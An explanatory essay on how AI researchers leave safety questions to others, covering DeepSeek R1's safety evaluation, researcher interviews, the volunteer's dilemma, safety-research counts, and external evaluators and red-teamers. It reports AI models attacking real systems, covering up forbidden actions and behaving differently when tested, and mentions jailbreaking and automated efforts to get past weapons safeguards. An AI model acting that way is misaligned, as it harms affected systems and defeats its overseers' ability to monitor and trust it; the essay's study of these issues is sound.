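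The team also did some of the work itself, testing R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreak attacks, and it published the results in a supplement. Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They rate it as superior when R1 runs with a separate risk control system.

Those two ratings apply to different users. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1, and people who run their own copy without such a system get only the moderate level of safety. They can also retrain the model, which Guo and colleagues concede could weaken its built-in protections. In the statement, the team doesn't offer a remedy for this or ask anyone else to find one. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) presented open models' vulnerability to malicious attacks as the study's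 main finding.

R1 had been out for about eight months by the time the results appeared in *Nature*. The referees could ask the team to report more about the model's safety, but they had no say over its release.

Peer review also left some questions unanswered. A critic writing on a website run by *Nature*'s publisher, in a post titled *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, calls R1's safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests are static, meaning they use a fixed set of attacks. Real attackers keep trying new ones until something works. The critic also found no discussion of who is responsible if R1 produces harmful content, and no information on the exact source of the training data or whether it is biased.

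## Why do researchers leave these questions to others, and when is that reasonable?

Researchers write impact statements and rebuttals for people who will judge their paper, so the reasons they give there may not be their real ones. They can be franker in anonymous interviews. In *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists about the unintended consequences of their research, meaning any side effects on society that the researchers had not aimed for, including foreseeable ones.

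All 20 said that researchers should think about such consequences throughout a project, but Do and colleagues concluded that none did so proactively. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none. They tended to consider the subject when a form required it, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement, or after something had gone wrong.

Of the 20 researchers, 18 had already run into an unexpected problem. One put a demonstration of a language system online and expected few visitors. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and eventually issued a disclaimer. Another learned of an overlooked problem from comments on Reddit and changed research topics. Some of the problems were much smaller, such as test users finding some content in an app inappropriate, so the figure doesn't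 mean that 18 researchers had harmed anyone.

"None" may be slightly too strong. One doctoral student recalled an advisor rejecting a research idea because of its possible harmful uses, which is foresight even if it followed no procedure.

Do and colleagues identified four ways in which the researchers deflected responsibility, mostly without intending to:

- They relied on other people to think about consequences. Doctoral students counted on their advisors, while some professors assumed that ethics courses had prepared the students.
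- They relied on institutional review boards, although the US rules for these boards exclude a study's effects on society from review.
- They believed that good intentions made harm unlikely.
- They doubted that their own work would have much effect. One thought that anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news would probably choose a different model.

The last reason is surprising because all 20 researchers had worked in or with industry, and Do and colleagues had chosen them for research that could lead to systems the public uses. Many said their work was still at too early a stage to matter, but none could say at what stage it would start to matter.

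They described more practical obstacles. They were under pressure to publish quickly, had no established method for anticipating harm, and rarely worked with people from other backgrounds. A new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". Two researchers who discovered problems after publication wanted to warn their readers, but found that they would have to retract the paper or add substantial new results.

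Like the interviews by Smith and colleagues, these interviews can't show how common each reason is. Only nine of the 20 interviewees worked mainly in AI, and all were at research-intensive universities in North America. The sample left out theorists and company employees, who write many capability papers. Interviewees may also have exaggerated their concern, which would make the gap between their opinions and their habits look wider than it is.

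### What surveys add

Surveys reach more people but collect less detail about what they do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Strong majorities said that the field should prioritize safety research and that machine learning institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. But a researcher can support institutional review and still do very little of it themselves. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and the field has changed since then.

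In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran a much larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They invited 99,516 authors of AI preprints and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most, and sorted the 3,718 written answers by topic.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
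| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Models as black boxes | 3.8% |

Up to a fifth of the answers were about what users might do with AI. The exact share may be lower, because an answer could count under more than one topic. Two of the most common arguments in impact statements are also about this danger. A researcher who thinks the main danger comes from users has less reason to look for it in the model. This is an inference, because the question was about worries and not about who should deal with them.

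O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, and the people who answered may care more about these subjects than those who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. That result and the answers of the 272 risk experts, who assigned most responsibility to AI developers and governments, suggest that experts want someone with authority to act. But wanting regulation doesn't settle who should run a bias test on a new method, and no recent survey seems to cover whether researchers think that job belongs to the authors, to specialists or to the company that deploys the method.

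### How modular software divides responsibility

The way engineers build software also encourages them to leave problems to others. They assemble systems from ready-made modules, and to use a module they need to know only what goes in and what comes out. This lets thousands of people contribute to a system that nobody fully understands.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power, abilities or job. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that modularity splits up the knowledge a person would need to feel responsible. Suppose one team collects photographs, another trains a face recogniser on them, and a third builds the recogniser into a door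 lock. The first team doesn't know about the lock, and the third doesn't know whose faces are missing from the photographs.

Interviews can't show that modularity causes people to disown a problem, since engineers who want to avoid the problem could also use modularity as an excuse. But the explanation fits capability papers well, because their authors publish a component for other people to build on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which draws on the same interviews, notes that people may take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

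*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the eventual user of a system may not learn about its risks:

1. A supplier knows about a risk but keeps it to itself, probably for commercial reasons.
2. The supplier doesn't realise that it has created a risk.
3. The risk arises only when someone combines parts from several suppliers.

Researchers have good reason to leave some testing to whoever assembles the system, because nobody can test every combination of components in advance. But suppliers have little excuse for withholding flaws they already know about. When nobody keeps good records of who did what, each participant can plausibly blame another, which *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls a "nobody's fault" environment.

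### Boundary work

Researchers have long argued about where their responsibility ends. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) introduced the term "boundary work" for how scientists publicly attribute selected qualities to science to separate it from another activity. They choose the qualities to suit the occasion. For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall emphasised useful facts when contrasting science with religion, and abstract theory when contrasting it with engineering.

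Gieryn describes a closely related case from 1982, when some US officials feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from published American research and wanted tighter controls on it. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued that universities should be free of such controls because they produced basic knowledge, not recipes for hardware, and that the leaks came from sources such as equipment sales and espionage. Yet the same panel told legislators that America's technological leadership depended on science, and hinted that the government was spending too little on it. The panel thus credited science with producing technology when it discussed funding, even though it had separated the two to argue that universities weren't to blame for the leaks.

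Gieryn argues that a line between producing knowledge and using it protects scientists from blame for what others do with their results. Machine learning researchers can draw the same line within a single paper by promising better medical diagnosis in the introduction and then calling the work purely theoretical in the impact statement. The influential papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned benefits to society far more often than harms. This kind of boundary work would produce that imbalance, but so would authors who had never thought about harm.

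Gieryn did not accuse the panel of bad faith, because research really is both basic and useful. A paper on a new training algorithm can be both too. But researchers who can foresee a use well enough to advertise it also know enough to consider how it might go wrong.

### The problem of many hands

Even people who accept some responsibility can find it hard to say how much is theirs. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government policy that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. It applies easily to an AI system that passes from a dataset's creators to a model's developers and then to a company and its customers.

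Thompson rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame everyone together, but he did not conclude that nobody is responsible. In *The Problem of Many Hands*, a later version of the argument, Thompson (2004) held people responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009) also think it too quick to conclude that responsibility disappears when people act together.

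Officials who want to escape blame can deny that they caused the harm, knew of the danger, or had a choice. Thompson (2017) examines all three excuses in *Designing Responsibility*, and researchers who write capability papers can use each of them.

An author can often say truthfully that another laboratory would have published the method anyway. But the other laboratory could say the same, and if this excused everyone, no one would be responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the result would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else had stepped in.

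Ignorance excuses people only if they weren't negligent. Thompson writes that an executive can be responsible for a particular subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By the same standard, the developers of a face recogniser can be responsible for a wrongful arrest they didn't predict, because they should know that such systems can make more errors on some groups of faces than on others.

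When people say they had no choice, they usually mean they had no good choice. For example, a doctoral student with five days to write a rebuttal may be unable to audit a model for bias, but can still tell readers that nobody has audited it.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. No single team caused "harm from AI", but only a few people could have prevented the outcome "nobody tested this recogniser on dark skin before its release".

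The analogy with government has limits. Thompson recommends that organisations appoint someone to watch for dangers, but a research field has no head who could make the appointment. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how, even inside organisations, responsibility can become so diluted that nobody has to answer for a failure.

### The case for leaving it to others

Leaving safety questions to others can be the most efficient choice for the field. In a hypothetical case, a fairness specialist could audit a new model in two days, but the model's developers would need three weeks because they would have to learn which groups to compare, which measures to use and how large a sample they need. If every team did its own audit, the field would spend more time on audits, and the audits would be worse.

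Researchers who are skilled in machine learning can lack the skills that safety work requires. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. A team that knows little about how people attack language models might try twenty obvious tricks, see the model refuse them all and call it safe. Readers might then skip a proper test, which would leave them worse off than if the team had tested nothing.

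Guesses about social effects can mislead in a similar way, which is one reason authors give for leaving them to practitioners. One language researcher interviewed by Do and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before seeing a system in the real world. O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociology research suggesting that people close to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. An author who declines to speculate may therefore be showing good judgement.

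Some methods also have no specific application to assess. A faster way to train neural networks could help someone build a tumour detector, a spam generator or a weather forecast. Whether it harms anyone depends on data, users and laws that may not exist yet. Researchers could list a hundred possible uses and still leave out the one that mattered.

Do and colleagues want researchers to do much more, but they accept part of this argument and say that not every computer scientist has to become an ethicist.

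### Why authors still have a role

The argument from specialisation does not account for the time it takes to hand over the work. The developers know which data they discarded, which training runs failed and where the output starts to go wrong, and much of this never reaches the paper. Suppose a fairness specialist can audit a system in two days, while its developers would need three weeks. If the specialist first has to spend four weeks rebuilding the system, the developers would finish sooner. Specialists save time only when authors make the handover easy, for example by releasing the model, its code and a record of the training data.

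The authors are also the only people certain to be involved when problems are easiest to correct. A team that notices before training that its photographs show mostly light-skinned people can look for more photographs of people with darker skin. If it notices after training, it also has to retrain the model and repeat its experiments. Once other people have downloaded the model and built products with it, the team can't recall every copy.

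The claim that a method has no fixed use is true of much theory, but it is much weaker for a finished model that anyone can download and run. Even when nobody knows how people will use a method, authors can measure some of its properties, such as whether it memorises its training examples, fails without warning or exaggerates a skew in the data.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because authors are usually better placed to find out how a system behaves, and specialists and users to judge how that behaviour would affect people. A team can also bring in a specialist during the work, as OpenAI did for its GPT-3 paper, although one of the professors in the study by Do and colleagues rarely had time to involve outside experts.

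### Why a shared task can go undone

Leaving a task to others works only if one of them takes it on. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann devised a simple game to show why that may not happen even when everyone wants the task done. His *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) connected the game with the diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists had described as people's tendency to help less when others are present.

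Suppose that *N* research teams use the same method, and each would gain *b* from knowing whether the method is biased. If at least one team tests it and publishes the result, they all gain *b*. Testing costs a team *c*, which is less than *b*. The teams decide at the same time and can't consult one another.

A team does better by skipping the test if it expects someone else to run it, but if it expects nobody else to, it does better by running the test, because *b* − *c* is greater than zero. If identical teams all follow the same strategy, neither "always test" nor "never test" is stable. The stable strategy is to skip the test with some probability *q* that makes testing and skipping equally good for each team. If one option were better, every team would switch to it.

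A team that runs the test gets *b* − *c* for certain. A team that abstains gets *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 teams abstain too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). The two options are equally good when

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)).

Cancelling *b* on both sides and dividing by it leaves *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. Each team therefore abstains with probability

*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)),

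and the probability that all *N* teams abstain is

*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If the test costs a fifth of what it is worth to each team, *c*/*b* is 0.2.

| Number of teams | Chance that a given team abstains | Chance that nobody runs the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% |

The test is worth fifty times its cost to the ten teams combined, yet about one time in six nobody runs it. Adding teams makes this more likely, up to a limit of *c*/*b*. It can happen even if no team is careless. The game offers one explanation of how 20 researchers could sincerely call a task important and still not do it, though it can't show that this was their reason.

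People do better than the formula predicts. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people play the game once for money, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of either 5 or 8. For groups of 15, the formula gives about a 52% chance of at least one volunteer at the lower cost and 21% at the higher. All 12 groups of that size had a volunteer, as did the four larger groups of 39 to 103 people. Groups of three succeeded less often than the larger groups, 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

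In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha suggests that some people choose whatever protects them from the worst outcome, which in this game means volunteering. A larger group is more likely to include such a person. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that a task becomes less likely to get done as more people share it. But people can still all want something done and leave it to one another, as many of the groups of three did.

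Research also differs from the game in ways that change the odds, some for the worse. Most importantly, the people who would benefit from a safety test are often not researchers. If a test would spare thousands of job applicants from unfair rejection but is worth less to any research team than it costs, then *b* is smaller than *c* for every team, and none has a self-interested reason to run it. One volunteer may also not be enough, since a bias test on one dataset reveals little about another. Teams may also fail to volunteer because they don't know the task exists.

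Someone is also more likely to take up these questions because the work is easier for some people than for others. The authors already have the system running, and some specialists already have the tests. Specialists can also earn a salary and a publication from the work, so they may lose nothing overall by doing it.

Teams can also read one another's papers and wait to see who acts. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) shows that players who can observe each other have to decide how long to wait. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but roughly two thirds of those did so only in the last moments. Researchers have no such time limit, and the closest thing to one is the day someone deploys the system. A team that waits until then has missed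 the easiest time to change it.

The game also has *N* outcomes in which the test always gets done, one for each possible volunteer. In each, one team runs the test, the others know that it will, and nobody has a reason to change their behaviour. The difficulty is choosing one of these outcomes without talking. Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely. Authors who write that "the community should study this" haven't chosen a volunteer, so all *N* teams can go on waiting. If they arrange for a particular group to run the test, the other teams no longer have to guess whether someone will.

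### Conditions for a reasonable deferral

The arguments on both sides suggest four conditions under which authors can reasonably leave a question about harm to someone else:

1. They name a recipient, specific enough that the people concerned would recognise themselves.
2. The recipient has the means to do the work, including skills, money and access to the system.
3. The authors pass on the information that the recipient needs.
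4. The recipient has time to finish before anyone deploys the system.

The first condition addresses the volunteer's dilemma, although naming people doesn't guarantee that there are enough of them or that they will accept the job. The second and third reflect Thompson's point that people aren't fully responsible for what they could not know or do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knows, controls and can prevent. For example, if a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders can't check the data for bias, so the company remains responsible for checking it. The fourth condition keeps the advantage of correcting problems early.

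Thompson also wants the people who watch for dangers in an organisation to know it well but be free of pressure from it, and he admits that these aims can conflict. The same conflict arises when a company's own staff test its model, because they have the best access to it but are the least free to report bad news.

Mate and colleagues' warning to clinics about data-entry mistakes meets these conditions for a reasonable deferral. The warning is clearly meant for clinics, and a clinic that reads it before adopting the algorithm can check its own records.

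Li and colleagues left open whether their agents at Meta affect some users differently, and this fails all four tests. They named nobody to investigate the question, outsiders lack the user data needed to answer it, and the team had already tried the new ranking on real users.

The conditions should be looser when a method is far from any use. Researchers who prove a new convergence result can't name the hospital that might rely on it in ten years, and it would be silly to delay the proof until they could. They can still state the assumptions under which it holds, so that whoever builds on it can check whether those assumptions are met. The conditions should be strictest for a model that its developers are about to release. If they can't find anyone able to run a test in time, they can run it themselves, pay a specialist or delay the release. Otherwise, they should at least tell users that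 nobody has run the test, rather than imply that someone else will.

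## Who does the work that papers leave undone?

Six groups might take up a question about harm that a paper's authors leave open:

| Group | What reaches them | What they can examine | Who pays | What they can't do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic specialists | Published papers and code | Open models, and closed ones from the outside | Universities and grant-makers | See private training data or customers' use |
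| Company safety teams | Their employer's models before release | Most things inside the company | The employer | Publish or stop a release without its consent |
| Outside evaluators and government institutes | Models that companies share | Whatever the agreement allows | Donors or taxpayers | Usually, insist on access that a company refuses |
| Firms that deploy a model | A finished model and its documentation | Their own product and customers | The firms | Look inside a closed model |
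| Users of open weights | A model they can download | The model's internal workings | The users | See the training data or repair other people's copies |
| Paid testers and data workers | Tasks that a company sets | A test version or a batch of data | The company or its contractor | Decide what happens to their findings |

The table describes typical arrangements, but individual contracts differ. Outside a company, people usually have to come across open questions on their own, because nobody sends a paper's list of future work to those who might do it.

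### How much safety research there is

Researchers don't agree on what to count as safety research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in AI research, had to write its own definition because the subject has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. In four counts, each using a different definition, safety research made up between 2% and 12.5% of papers.

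The lowest figure is an older one from ETO, which Semafor reported. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) gathered papers from twelve conferences and identified those on safety or ethics, first by keyword and then with a language model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI and compares leading companies with leading universities. The most recent count covers every paper that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, which a language model classified by title and abstract.

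| Papers counted | What qualified | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research in general (older count) | Safety, as ETO defines it | 2% |
| 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety only | 2.8% |
| The same papers | Safety, ethics or both | 6.3% |
| 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Safety, with interpretability but without fairness | 4.2% |
| 9,439 papers on generative AI, 2020–early 2025 | Safety and reliability | 12.5% |

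Including or excluding one subject can greatly change the share of papers counted as safety research. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, so excluding it would lower the share from 4.2% to 3.0%. Including ethics more than doubles Roytburg and Miller's figure. They also included three specialist conferences, which had about 1,600 papers in total. If all of those papers qualified, the share at the other nine conferences would be 4.8%.

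The trend in safety papers is more reliable than their estimated share in any one year, because the three-conference count used the same definition throughout. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), though the 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS. The number of other papers for every safety paper fell from about 300 in 2019 to about 11 in 2026. Some of the growth may come from authors describing work as safety that they would once have called robustness.

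Headcounts are rougher. One estimate for 2025 is that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It covers staff at organisations known for such work, so it must miss many academics. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University alone contributed to 646 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, by ETO's broader definition. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

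### Academic specialists

University researchers who study fairness or interpretability choose their own problems, and someone else's impact statement doesn't oblige them to work on the ones it mentions. The specialists are also split into separate communities. A paper on a new image generator might raise one question about skin tone and another about deliberate misuse, and the people who could answer them seldom write papers together.

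Roytburg and Miller studied a co-authorship network of 4,564 authors who had each written at least two of the safety or ethics papers. They report that 83.1% of links joined two people on the same side. Within each group the share was lower, at 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links. This is because a link between the two sides counts in both groups' totals but only once in the overall total.

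However, they fit together exactly only if every author belongs to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller put 51% of these authors in a mixed category because their papers matched keywords from both lists, and the definition of the measure doesn't mention that category. The separation between people may therefore be less sharp than 83.1% suggests.

Roytburg and Miller's other results point to a modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. They found that 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics.

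This evidence doesn't show whether specialists and capability researchers read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider noisier, and they removed 95,887 papers on other subjects before building the network. Restoring those papers would show how often specialists write with capability researchers. ETO reports that safety articles from Carnegie Mellon averaged 90 citations each, so people are reading them, but the average doesn't show whether those citations came from capability teams or other safety researchers. Nobody appears to have published a count of citations between the two groups.

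It would be useful to count citations in both directions. If capability researchers cite fairness research in their impact statements, they at least know who might work on the problem. If fairness researchers later cite the capability paper, someone may have started that work, although a paper can also be cited in passing, as one of twenty in a list.

Of the three questions, bias depends most on academics. Strauss and colleagues compared papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with papers from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing before release, and they studied bias less. Only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes deployment areas.

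Bias often shows up in how a product affects its users, and the companies hold the records of that use. The academics left to study it mostly work outside those companies, which is why Strauss and colleagues recommend giving external researchers more access to deployment data. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes one exception, a team that studies how people use the company's model, Claude, and offers a dataset to independent researchers, though the company still decides what the dataset includes.

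### Safety teams inside companies

A company's own staff can examine a model while it is still in training, without having to rebuild it from a published description. But their employer chooses the models they work on, so they will probably examine a method from a university paper only if the company starts using it.

Interpretability teams' priorities can also differ from what papers assume. Authors who leave a network's inner workings to interpretability research might expect the large laboratories to be working towards a full explanation. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was once the main aim of Anthropic's team, which has moved substantially towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe an earlier change at Google DeepMind,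 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that the team can solve directly.

Lindsey's reasons come from the newest models, some of which have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its steps. Staff therefore want tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

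These are good reasons, and the team has kept some basic science on its agenda. But because of the change, two of the best-placed groups now spend less time on the general question of how a network reaches its outputs. Researchers who left that question to the field in a 2021 paper may have expected more people at these two companies to be working on it.

Ethics workers employed by a company may still have little influence over it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on interviews with 25 ethics workers in technology companies and observations of industry workshops and training. It found that companies' stated commitments had become disconnected from their practices, so ethics workers had to bring about change themselves through persuasion and diplomacy. Colleagues mostly approved of their goals, but the workers still met several kinds of friction when they tried to put those goals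 into practice. The study's subtitle describes the outcome as an "individualization of risk".

An ethics worker who has to persuade a product team to run a bias test is in a weaker position than one who can require it. The interviews can't show how many ethics workers are in that position, and they predate much of the growth in safety staff. They also concern ethics work, whereas a team that tests for weapons-related knowledge under a formal company policy may have more authority.

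### Outside evaluators and government institutes

Independent evaluators and their budgets have grown quickly. METR is a nonprofit that mainly studies what AI agents can do by themselves and whether people can keep them under control. Its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

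METR's list of assessments goes back to March 2023 and covers finished models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, because millions of people use those models. Evaluators of this kind do work that a few companies leave undone, but they pass over most of the thousands of papers counted above and will probably never look at a meta-learning method or a clustering algorithm from a conference paper.

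Outside evaluators also cover only some subjects. OpenAI says the outside tests it arranged for GPT-5 covered long-running autonomy, scheming, deception and evasion of oversight, planning laboratory experiments, and offensive hacking. The list doesn't include bias, so these evaluators were not asked to examine a question that companies' own researchers have been leaving to academics.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is insufficient:

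1. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage there.
2. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
3. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo gives the example of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it.

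Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it is one of the organisations that would do the embedded work, but the conclusion has some independent support. METR staff spent three weeks inside Anthropic, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI, testing the systems that monitor each company's own agents. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

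In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give evaluators longer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can examine the evidence on the public's behalf. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

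The terms of the agreements differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements with OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
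| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within set limits | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Public reports, with the right to describe the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

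Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards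 exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

The restriction on conversations matters because an outside evaluator can request only what they know about. An employee might mention in passing that a test kept failing and that someone rewrote it, which no list of documents would have prompted the evaluator to ask about.

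More access doesn't always let the public see more. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could at least say that there were redactions and list much of what they covered.

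That is still better than having only the company's word, but it is weaker than ordinary science because nobody else can check METR's reasoning against the evidence. The same was true earlier in the year, when several companies gave METR their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

Companies have reasons for caution. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly accept such a delay for software flaws, but it is harder to justify when the finding shows that a company's safety claim was wrong,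 because readers may be relying on that claim in the meantime.

Financial ties other than fees can also compromise an assessor's independence. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, one of its four assessors, about a possible acquisition or partnership. A firm that hopes to sell itself to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI's rules for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and both seem warranted here.

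Government institutes have more secure funding because it comes from taxpayers, but they have also depended on companies for access to models. In survey answers published as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with private evaluators. It gave assessors early versions of its o3 model and the release candidates. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer criticised government testing in an issue headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

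### Firms that deploy models and people who download them

A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model gets the finished model and whatever documentation comes with it. The company is in the best position to test the tool on its own applicants. If it finds the tool rejects too many older people, it can add a check, change its instructions to the model or stop using it. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the company can't inspect the network to find the cause.

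It is unclear how often such firms run these tests, because they seldom have a reason to publish the results. Strauss and colleagues found a gap in research on high-stakes uses, which makes the firms' job harder because a hospital or bank has less published work to copy.

People who download an open-weight model can examine its internal activity and run as many tests as they can afford without the developer's permission. METR, for example, assessed DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company involvement. It posted the R1 assessment in March 2025, about six months before *Nature* published the model's peer-reviewed safety results.

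This is a strong argument for releasing weights, at least for getting safety questions answered. Releasing weights also helps academics who study interpretability, because they need access to a network to read its internal activity. With a closed model, usually only company staff and invited guests have that access.

Open weights don't include the training data, so a user who finds a bias may be unable to trace it to its source. If somebody publishes a corrected version, it protects only the people who install it.

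### Paid testers and data workers

Companies also hire people to attack their models before release, a practice called red-teaming. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They tested successive versions over about four months, so unlike academics who read about the model after its release, they could influence safeguards that OpenAI was still building.

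When developers have tested a model only in English, a paid tester in another country may be the first to find out whether its safeguards work in another language.

In a bug bounty, a company pays testers only if they find a way past its safeguards. Someone who searches for a week and finds nothing has also produced useful evidence, but earns nothing for it.

Part of this work is already being automated. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that would match or exceed the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty at getting past its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons safeguards. Automation suits that task because the target is clear and the system can make many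 attempts. Judging whether a joke in a regional dialect is degrading takes a different kind of knowledge, which the comparison didn't test.

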